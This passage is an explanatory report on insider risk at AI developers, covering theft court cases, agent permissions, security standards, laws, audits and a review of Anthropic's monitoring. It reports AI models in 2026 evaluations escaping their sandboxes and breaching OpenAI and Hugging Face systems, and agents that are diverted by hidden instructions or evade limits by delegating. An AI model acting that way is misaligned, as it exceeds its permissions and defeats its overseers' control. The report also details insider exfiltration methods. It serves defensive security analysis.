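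Such a tool might find someone who sold a training method to a rival, but also someone who told a journalist that a safety test had been skipped. Employees know this, and some will stay silent. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, after an internal investigation. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting research secrets or punishing criticism, and colleagues may have been just as unsure.

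Defenders of strict secrecy can reply that a whistleblower doesn't need a journalist because she can go to the authorities. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), as enacted in 2025, also forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person in the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

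The whistleblower protection in SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who discovers the same danger would have to rely on more general laws. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and a reckless test may be legal. Project secrecy further reduces the number of possible whistleblowers.

A developer could go further than these laws require by stating in its confidentiality agreements that they never prevent a report to a regulator, keeping the security team from reading the anonymous channel, and having someone outside that team approve any search for a leak's source. These steps would put few secrets at greater risk, because someone stealing a training method for a rival has no reason to send it to the attorney general.

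### AI agents that work with staff permissions

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. It often works with the permissions of the employee who started it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that if a model deployed inside a government agency has goals its developers did not intend, it can pose a risk functionally indistinguishable from that of a human employee. It adds that existing insider-risk programmes have not adapted to this risk.

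Accounts of the revised CISA guide differ on which AI risks it covers. SecureWorld and Infosecurity Magazine describe its new AI material as limited to the use of AI to deceive employees. Security Today's summary also mentions insiders who poison training data, alter a model's parameters or put sensitive information into unapproved AI tools. The insider is still a person in that broader description, and SecureWorld points out that the guide does not cover AI agents acting with their own permissions.

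Agents also make human insiders more dangerous. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) assesses both people and models by means, motive and opportunity. An internal model, perhaps without its usual safety filters, can give a malicious employee technical skills they lack. Vetting and training mainly address motive, and access controls address opportunity. According to the report, safety arguments based on a model's lack of means are likely to weaken as models become more capable, so developers will have to rely more on limiting motive and opportunity.

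Suppose an engineer unlocks her laptop with a fingerprint at 9 a.m. and asks an agent to fix a bug. The agent works until midnight and opens 40,000 files. The fingerprint check shows that she was at the laptop at 9 a.m., but not whether the agent kept to the task or was diverted by a malicious instruction hidden in a file. If the agent used her account, the log contains 40,000 entries under her name, and an investigator can't tell which files she opened herself.

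Four measures would reduce this problem.

An AI agent gets its own account, and the log records which engineer and task it acted for. Monitoring software can then compare the agent with other agents. Accessing 40,000 files in a day would be alarming for a person but may be routine for an agent, so mixing the two in one account makes the baseline unreliable for both.

**Short-lived credentials.** A credential is a secret, such as a digital token, that a program uses to prove its identity. If an agent's token expires after an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour. The agent has to request a new token each hour, and the system can refuse if the task has ended or someone has raised an alarm. Without such a check, an automatically renewed token would be little better than a permanent one.

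**Minimum permissions.** If an engineer who can read 400 repositories asks an agent to fix a fault in one of them, the agent should be able to read that repository and propose a change, with no access to her email or the other 399. Haber recommends giving both people and agents only the permissions a task needs, for a limited time. If an agent starts other agents to help, none of them should receive more permissions than it has. Otherwise an agent could escape its limits by delegating.

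Each AI agent needs a named human owner who is accountable for its purpose, receives its alerts and can stop it. When that person changes jobs or leaves, the company must assign a new owner or shut the agent down. Otherwise, the agent could keep using a former employee's permissions long after that person has left.

These measures slow work down because an engineer may have to approve extra access several times a day. The engineer will eventually start approving requests without reading them. A company can avoid some of these requests by defining standard sets of permissions for common tasks. Even with these measures, an agent with permission to change one repository can put a flaw in it, so someone has to review its changes.

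In FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio cites a DCSA bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had minimal or no visibility into their agents' activity. Illumio sells a remedy for this problem, but the figure comes from a government agency. Frontier developers may well have better visibility than the organisations surveyed.

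### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic and Meta have reported similar incidents in testing, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*.

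According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is responding by separating its research programs more strictly from each other and from the internet, and by further restricting access to model weights. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) adds that OpenAI is tightening permissions across its research systems. Neither account specifies how many people or programs lost access.

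OpenAI now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. Software examines the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a small unit of text). Suspicious cases go to automated investigators, which read the model's written reasoning and check what it did with its tools. OpenAI had already used such monitors on much of its work, but not on the July evaluations. It later ran its current system on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That result is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved the monitor with knowledge of this incident, so it may do less well on the next one.

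For the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The opposite rule makes sense for people. A company should not suspend an employee over an alert that is probably wrong, because she may lose her reputation, whereas a paused agent loses some time and can resume where it stopped. The rule for agents still depends on a low rate of false alarms. If a company ran 100,000 agent tasks a day and wrongly flagged 1% of them as severe, staff would have 1,000 alarms to check. At ten minutes each, that is 167 hours, or a full day's work for about 21 people.

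OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The equivalent for human staff would be one full-time observer for every five employees. Few companies would pay for that, and most employees would not tolerate it.

OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams have to respond, and who may stop a run or allow it to restart. One of its teams had noticed some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how serious it was.

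## What known insider cases show about the controls

Court cases are the best public evidence of how insiders take information from AI developers, because the accusers must describe what happened in some detail. Of the four recent cases below, only the one against Linwei Ding of Google has ended in a conviction. The accusations against Abdulrahman Alfozan of OpenAI and against three engineers from San Jose are unproven. A judge has dismissed a claim by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, that OpenAI obtained xAI's secrets through a former xAI engineer.

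### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software that makes chips run AI work efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google gave access to the secrets he took only to employees whose duties related to them. Ding was one of those employees, so he didn't have to get around the access limits.

For about 11 months from May 2022, he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal Google account. During that time he negotiated a senior job at one Chinese start-up and began planning his own.

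The first indictment covered more than 500 files. By the trial there were 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says more than 2,000 of those pages contained trade secrets. The secrets included the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges concerned research secrets and did not involve model weights.

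Google had software for catching such transfers, but it relied partly on labels such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed these labels, according to The Wire China. The search was also harder because Google's tracking software recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's documents counted as one event, they made up roughly one event in 1.7 million over the whole period. But the documents were unevenly spread, with 129 files in the first batch alone, and a simple count of files going to a personal account might have exposed that batch without any labels.

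Google did notice a later, much smaller upload of 66 files, which Ding made to a second personal account in December 2023. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and the investigator closed the case. Google evidently had not searched its older logs, which recorded the main theft.

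Ding took that call from China, where it was one in the morning. On the same day, his badge opened a Google building in California. A colleague had scanned it there on 4, 6 and 8 December, according to the indictment quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). The colleague, his intern, testified that Ding had not told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google began requiring office attendance in 2023.

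Google's systems were supposed to raise an alert when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but The Wire China reports that they missed this mismatch. If many people were swiping badges for colleagues who worked from home, such alerts may have been too common for anyone to take seriously, though that is a guess.

Google discovered the main theft only after an unidentified outsider told it in late December that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of his own company. Google then reviewed his upload history and the video from the building's entrance. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, which is fair for the 66 files but not for the thousands of pages before them.

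Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour of the tip but left his laptop working. The next morning he came to the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDF files from the laptop before Google locked it remotely. The deletions did not hide the theft, because Google had logged his earlier activity. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

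In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. That article puts his fine at $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. By October Ding was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

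The convictions do not establish that anyone else received the files. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded them, and his lawyers called them personal notes. A defence expert witness thought it very implausible that someone could rebuild Google's system from the files.

A fingerprint reader at the entrance would have prevented the use of the borrowed badge. However, the badge was scanned seven months after the main uploads ended, so a reader could at most have revealed his absence sooner. An egress limit would also have made little difference. At 10 megabits a second, all 14,000 pages would have left in about 19 minutes, assuming an average of 100 kilobytes a page.

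Blocking uploads from work laptops to personal accounts would have stopped the method he used. He could still have photographed his screen, but capturing the same material at ten seconds a page would have taken 39 hours. Shorter access lists might have reduced what he could copy, although much of it concerned his own job. The easiest chance to catch him sooner was probably the interview in December. A search of his full upload history before the investigator accepted the signed statement would have exposed him three weeks earlier.

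### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in a conference room that only executives and their assistants could book. They say he was not authorized to enter it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. The published accounts of the complaint do not describe the door, so it is unclear whether the intruder defeated a lock or walked in.

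OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. It was about the size of a thumb. OpenAI called it sophisticated and said it was designed to avoid detection. Prosecutors identified the main part as a small computer that costs $24 on Amazon. Both descriptions could be right, since anyone with programming skills can add encryption to cheap hardware.

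OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card, but prosecutors say they found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices. Dozens were of meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He kept AI-generated transcripts and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox, according to a court filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). Prosecutors also say his phone held photographs of a confidential document about a partnership.

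Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings within three weeks of September, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times article. But the Justice Department says the recorder was installed around 28 September, according to Hindustan Times' *No spy story*. If both are right, most of the recordings came from another device or an earlier hiding place. OpenAI staff did find a second, similar recorder in an unattended bag that held Alfozan's wallet and identification, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

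A routine check uncovered the first recorder, Antena 3 reports. OpenAI then used its own AI models to work out what the device was and who had planted it. The conference room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded Alfozan near the room nearly a dozen times in September. Nobody had a reason to study that footage until the recorder was found. OpenAI added a camera to the room, and prosecutors say it filmed him checking behind the television.

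Prosecutors also allege that he used Codex, an OpenAI tool available to staff, to plan the recordings. He reportedly asked it about meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. He also asked about OpenAI's dealings with Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, and with the Saudi communications ministry, including what colleagues had written on Slack about a ministry visit. To prevent such searches, a company would have to hide executives' calendars from most staff or investigate repeated questions about meetings unrelated to the employee's work.

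In October OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. That statement doesn't cover spoken conversations in the room, where staff discussed technical research, product plans and commercial partnerships.

Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, the only charge against him. His lawyers describe him as an over-curious tinkerer and deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government. In November, prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, one prosecutor said his computer had contained trade-secret material. The statements are compatible because having such material does not by itself prove theft.

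On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

If the allegations are true, a door reader that admitted only people on a short list could have kept Alfozan out when the room was empty. It would not have helped if someone had left the door open for a cleaner. A camera inside would have filmed whoever planted the device, and more frequent searches would have reduced the number of meetings the device recorded. Data segregation offers little protection in such a room, because executives may discuss several secret projects in one afternoon. A data egress limit would not stop someone from carrying the recorder out in a pocket.

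### xAI's claims over a former engineer

As a senior engineer at xAI, Xuechen Li learned about the training of its Grok models. xAI sued him in August 2025 (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). A month later it also sued OpenAI, alleging that former xAI employees had taken confidential information, including source code, when they left for jobs at OpenAI.

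Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. The second version focused on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that he had discussed confidential information connected with Grok 4, a model it released in July 2025. It also argued that OpenAI wanted this information because OpenAI was behind in reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good answers.

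The judge dismissed that version too, on 15 June 2026, and barred xAI from filing the claim again. She found that xAI had not shown that Li disclosed trade secrets in the presentation or that OpenAI induced him to misappropriate any, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. The ruling did not decide xAI's separate suit against Li, so whether he took anything from xAI is still in dispute.

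The accusations became public through xAI's lawsuits against a competitor. That is weaker evidence than a criminal investigation, in which the FBI can search homes and devices. The case is still useful because the secrets were allegedly passed on through speech, which door readers and network rules can't control. Judge Lin pointed out that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that treating such questions as an attempt to obtain secrets could make employers liable for ordinary interviews.

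The hiring company has more control over what a candidate reveals in an interview than the company losing the engineer. It can tell candidates before a presentation to leave out confidential material, and have interviewers stop anyone who starts to reveal it. Doing so is in its own interest, since a stolen method in its code could bring years of litigation.

### Three engineers and photographed screens

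In February 2026 a grand jury indicted two sisters, Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google before moving to another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. The alleged secrets concerned processor security and cryptography, not AI models, but the methods would work just as well against an AI developer. The account below consists of allegations from the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

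The sisters used their jobs to obtain confidential files. Samaneh sent hundreds of them to an outside messaging platform, in channels named after each of the three defendants. The group then copied Google's files to personal devices and to the other two employers' work computers, perhaps without those employers' knowledge.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. Google told CNBC that routine monitoring had caught it, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*. Samaneh then signed a statement, which prosecutors say was false, that she had shared nothing outside the company. Google accepted a similar statement from Ding a few months later. Such a statement can support an obstruction charge or a lawsuit later, but a company can't tell from it whether copies exist.

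After Samaneh lost her access, she and her husband allegedly switched to photographing hundreds of computer screens over several months. The night before the couple flew to Iran in December 2023, she took about 24 photographs of her husband's work screen. The photographs were later opened in Iran on one of her devices.

Monitoring of outgoing files worked here, although hundreds had already left. It could not recover the copies, and it can't detect a phone pointed at a screen. Even if Khosravi had been the only person on the access list and had used a biometric login, his wife could still have read the document over his shoulder. His employer could have limited the most sensitive files to computers in an office where staff must leave their phones outside. It could also have faintly marked every page with the reader's name, which would identify the source of a photograph, but only if the company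 eventually saw it.

### The four cases against the controls

The table gives the likely effect of each control if the unproven allegations are true.

| Control | Ding: convicted of theft | Alfozan: charged, denies it | Li: claim against OpenAI dismissed | Three engineers: indicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric door reader | Stops the borrowed badge, not the copying | May stop or record entry to the room | No effect | No effect |
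| Shorter access lists | Reduce what he could copy | Hide meeting details, not speech | Reduce what he knew | Reduce what they could copy |
| Block on uploads to outside accounts | Stops his route; photographs are slower | No effect on the recorder | No effect on the presentation | Stops the first route, not photographs |
| File-transfer logs | Recorded the theft; Google checked them after a tip | May record copied documents | No effect on the presentation | Exposed the transfers |
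| Cameras and room searches | Video exposed the badge scans | Search found the recorder; added camera filmed him | No effect | Little effect outside the office |

### Why known cases are a biased sample

These cases are public because someone noticed a problem and went to the authorities or to court. Ding's case almost stayed private. By 8 December 2023, Google had his signed statement and had closed its investigation. Without an outside tip, he would have flown to Beijing a month later, and Google might never have learned of the main theft.

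Careless thieves are easier to catch, so they are overrepresented in the public record. Suppose AI developers suffer 20 thefts, half by careless insiders and half by careful ones. If companies detect 50% of the careless thieves and 5% of the careful ones, they will find ten careless thieves for every careful one. About 91% of the known thieves will then be careless, compared with 50% of all thieves. A security team that studied only the known cases would prepare for careless thieves, such as those who upload files to their own accounts and boast on stage about their employer's technology.

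Companies and prosecutors also choose which cases to pursue. A company can dismiss an employee quietly to avoid the embarrassment of a trial. The Justice Department gave Ding's case maximum publicity, according to The Wire China, and senior US officials presented Alfozan's arrest as a national-security matter. A theft with a possible link to a foreign government is therefore more likely to become known than one that benefits a domestic competitor. We can't infer from the defendants' links to China, Saudi Arabia and Iran how common such links are among insiders who steal.

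The cases are also old for this industry. Two and a half years passed between Google's detection of the Ghandali transfers and the indictment, so most of the controls that OpenAI and Anthropic adopted in 2025 and 2026 have hardly had time to appear in court records. None of the four cases involves stolen model weights. That could mean the stricter protection of weights works, that few insiders try to take them, or that those who succeeded were never caught.

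It is even harder to learn from these cases how much theft biometric checks prevent. All the accused worked at the companies concerned, whereas a biometric check mainly stops people from using someone else's identity. When it stops an impostor, the impostor leaves and the log shows a failed scan, much like one from an employee with wet hands. Prosecutors don't bring cases over failed scans, so court records don't include the attempts that biometric checks stopped.

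A fair measurement of how well biometric readers prevent insider theft would compare similar offices with and without them, but such thefts are probably too rare for that. If a company suffered one theft every two years and the readers halved the rate, it would need decades of records to distinguish the improvement from chance. It could more easily send testers to the doors with borrowed badges and count how many get in before and after it installs the readers. Google could also have compared badge scans with laptop locations to estimate how often its employees swiped for each other. Either figure would help a company decide whether to buy readers, but neither would measure how many of the people turned away had come to steal.

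## Standards, law and outside checks

A developer that tests its door security by having people try to enter with borrowed badges doesn't have to disclose how many got in. Outsiders have to rely on what standards recommend, what laws require and what auditors get to see. The standards are far more detailed than the laws, but no law requires AI developers to follow them.

### RAND's controls for SL3

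In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 controls to protect model weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible, and a company is supposed to be able to phase them in over six to 12 months. A developer starting from nothing would have to add five to ten a week, so the estimate makes more sense for one that already has many of them.

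RAND adapted the controls from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue from which US federal agencies choose their security measures. NIST groups some entries into baselines, which are starting sets for systems of low, moderate or high importance, and leaves the rest as options. Several entries closely match measures that AI developers use or could use:

| Subject | What the catalogue asks for | Place in NIST's baselines |
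|---|---|---|
| Physical entry | Check each person's authorisation at the door and keep entry logs | All three |
| Entry airlocks | Install them at places the organisation chooses | Optional |
| Biometric login | Use systems that meet a quality level the organisation sets | Optional |
| Separation of duties | Identify duties that one person should not combine, and set access to match | Moderate and high |
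| Two-party authorisation | Require it for actions the organisation chooses | Optional |
| Insider programme | Set up a team from several disciplines to handle insider incidents | Applies to the whole organisation, outside the baselines |
| Departures | Disable access within a period the organisation sets | All three |

Biometric quality, airlocks and two-party authorisation are therefore optional in the catalogue. RAND's 2024 version of SL3 already called for approval by more than one person, so its new set probably goes beyond the federal baselines on that point, but RAND can't make any of the 262 controls compulsory.

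Many entries in NIST's catalogue also contain blanks for each company to fill in, such as how soon to disable a dismissed engineer's account. One company could choose an hour and another a month, and both could say they had implemented the same control. Outsiders therefore learn little from a company's claim to follow the catalogue unless it also publishes how it filled in the blanks.

RAND's separate guide to AI security, *Baseline Security Controls*, advises companies to control access with badge and biometric systems, guards and surveillance. A related RAND entry advises allowing only authorised personnel into areas with sensitive data. The advice, as worded, sets no minimum rate for detecting fakes, so a company could follow it with a fingerprint reader that accepts half of all fake fingers.

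The SL3 controls protect weights. For research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a parallel scale whose third level adds formal classification, compartmentalisation and insider-risk controls. The top two levels could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication, and some of the measures might need government help and years of preparation. Few researchers would accept those conditions at a company that competes for staff. The SL5 standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in May 2026 also builds on NIST's catalogue, so a company that uses the catalogue for SL3 would at least know the terminology when it works towards SL5.

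### Duties under European and state law

Companies that build the most capable models have security duties in the European Union, California and, soon, New York:

| Law | Does it cover insiders? | Does it name particular controls? | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the safety and security chapter of its code of practice | Yes, by name | Yes, several | European Commission; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
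| California's SB 53 | Yes, as "internal" parties | No | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Yes; the amended text largely follows California's | No | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

The EU's AI Act requires only adequate cybersecurity for these models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The code of practice fills in the details, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the act. Signatories must define which attackers their security should stop, and these must include insiders.

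The code lists background checks on employees and contractors who could reach unreleased weights or the systems that control access to them. Companies should also train staff to recognise and report insider threats, and regularly review who may access the weights. Only people whose work requires it should enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and companies should inspect these places for unauthorised people and devices. The code requires multifactor authentication but doesn't mention fingerprints or faces. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

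OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that its security is adequate.

California's approach is different because each large developer writes its own rules. The company must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer, and the attorney general can penalise it for failing to follow that framework. This makes a company's promises partly binding, but it also gives companies a reason to be vague. A company that promises two-party authorisation for every request could break the law by granting one at night when no second approver is available. It would run almost no such risk if it promised only "appropriate access controls".

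The rules also differ on what a company must report after a theft. Signatories of the EU code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of weights. In California, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a model's weights, the company might therefore have to report it to the EU within five days but not to California unless someone had been killed or injured.

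The security duties in these laws mainly concern model weights. Trade-secret law probably gives developers the strongest legal incentive to protect research secrets, because it protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A developer that lets every employee read a training method may find it harder to sue an employee who takes it to a rival. Access lists, door readers and signed confidentiality agreements are useful evidence in such a case. Privacy law covers users' conversations and employees' fingerprints.

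### Voluntary federal rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest.

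Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can presumably choose an auditor and agree the tests with it. At a later meeting with officials, the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Reuters lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending, but not Microsoft or Amazon, whose data centres hold other developers' weights.

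The accord is mainly about keeping models from doing harm or entering computer systems they shouldn't. As a side effect, it could improve defences against employees, since an auditor who checks whether an agent has too many permissions may notice that its owner does too.

In August 2026, the administration also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the text by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not tell whether the framework dealt with insiders.

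In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break their limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists practices such as giving agents the fewest permissions they need, sending their traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved connections, and using independent auditors. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. If an employee told an agent to copy the weights, that would therefore probably be an ordinary security incident. A company needs procedures for both, because its investigators may not know in the first hours which kind it is.

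### What the companies promise

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the California law and the EU code, and its security measures follow the code's headings closely. It protects unreleased weights with encryption, detailed logs, multifactor authentication and approval by more than one person. It limits how much data staff can extract through the software interfaces to those weights and regularly reviews who may use them. Access controls and inspections protect the buildings that host the weights.

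Here OpenAI itself states some of what had been known mainly from unnamed sources, including that outgoing connections are restricted by default. The framework doesn't say how many people can request access or how often approvers refuse. It also doesn't mention biometrics, although OpenAI's staff privacy policy does, so a control's absence from a framework is poor evidence that the company lacks it. For the EU, the framework is only a public summary of a fuller document.

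Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to the chief executive. The blogger thezvi noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this recommendation refers to RAND's SL4. He objected that if Anthropic thinks the industry needs these rules to be safe, then by its own account anything less from Anthropic is not enough. Anthropic could answer that it would fall behind less careful rivals if it were the only developer to follow these rules. That may be true, but doing less leaves its weights exposed to the same insiders.

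Anthropic has a separate framework for legal compliance. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin called it weaker than the company's main policy and said it had no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. If Calvin is right, the framework has the kind of vagueness that California's law encourages.

In their 2025 frameworks, the other companies commit to less on insiders or do so in more general terms. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's levels. It recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Because RAND left insiders out of SL2, the SL2 recommendation doesn't call for robust protection against Google's own staff.

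Microsoft's framework mentions insider threats among the dangers that security for high-risk models should address. In its own framework, Meta promises that if a model reaches the highest risk category, it will limit access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. Amazon's framework relies heavily on the general security of the company's cloud, including the Nitro servers. In its framework, xAI aims to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. That description covers both dishonest employees and criminals abroad, who call for different defences.

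### What ordinary security audits test

OpenAI supports its claims with SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. Business customers often ask for both before signing a contract.

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always in scope, and the company can add confidentiality or privacy. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually between three months and a year. The criteria include restricting physical access to data centres and other sensitive places, but the auditor tests the controls the company describes. If a company uses badge readers, the auditor tests those and doesn't require fingerprint readers.

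Suppose the company claims that a second person approves every request for model weights. The auditor might pick 25 of the year's 1,000 requests and look for a second name on each. If 1% of requests lacked proper approval, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22

The auditor would miss the problem nearly four times in five. An approver who never reads the reasons would also pass the audit, because his name is on every form.

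ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. An accredited body checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match them and corrects its mistakes. The standard lists 93 controls, including staff screening, separation of duties and physical entry, and a company can leave out a control if it explains why. A companion guide mentions biometrics as one possible way to control entry. Certificates last three years, with smaller checks in between.

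Both audits are useful because they catch neglect, such as accounts that still work months after their owners left. They show much less about whether a company could stop a patient researcher backed by a foreign intelligence service. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports only with customers who agree to keep them confidential, so the public learns that an audit happened but not which exceptions the auditor found.

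### Published ratings

Independent raters have mostly had to work from public documents. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the 2025 study that credited Anthropic with an insider-threat programme, scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government. The average score was 52% across all the promises but 17% for securing model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

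A zero means that the raters found no public evidence of security controls, so a company with excellent secret controls would score the same as one with none. The score for weights is still worrying because the companies had promised to invest in insider-threat safeguards, and most could have published a short description of them without making theft easier.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies on a wider range of safety practices. In December 2025 it gave no company a grade above C+. These grades are little help in judging access controls, because a company can earn one through good safety research even if its former employees' badges still work.

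### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's August report, which included examples that the company had cut from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

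They still thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

The monitoring covers AI models at work inside Anthropic, so the review is not direct evidence of how well the company monitors its employees. However, Anthropic discusses the security of its model weights in the same appendix, as one of several barriers that could block a misbehaving model, and readers of the public report cannot tell whether the cuts also make those barriers look better than they are.

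An honest company could have made the same redactions. An example of something the monitors missed is exactly what an attacker would want to read and what would embarrass the company most, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was removed for security or to protect the company's image.

METR called its review relatively lightweight. The review relied only on Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could judge the evidence Anthropic presented but could not search its logs for evidence it had left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and did not alter any conclusion.

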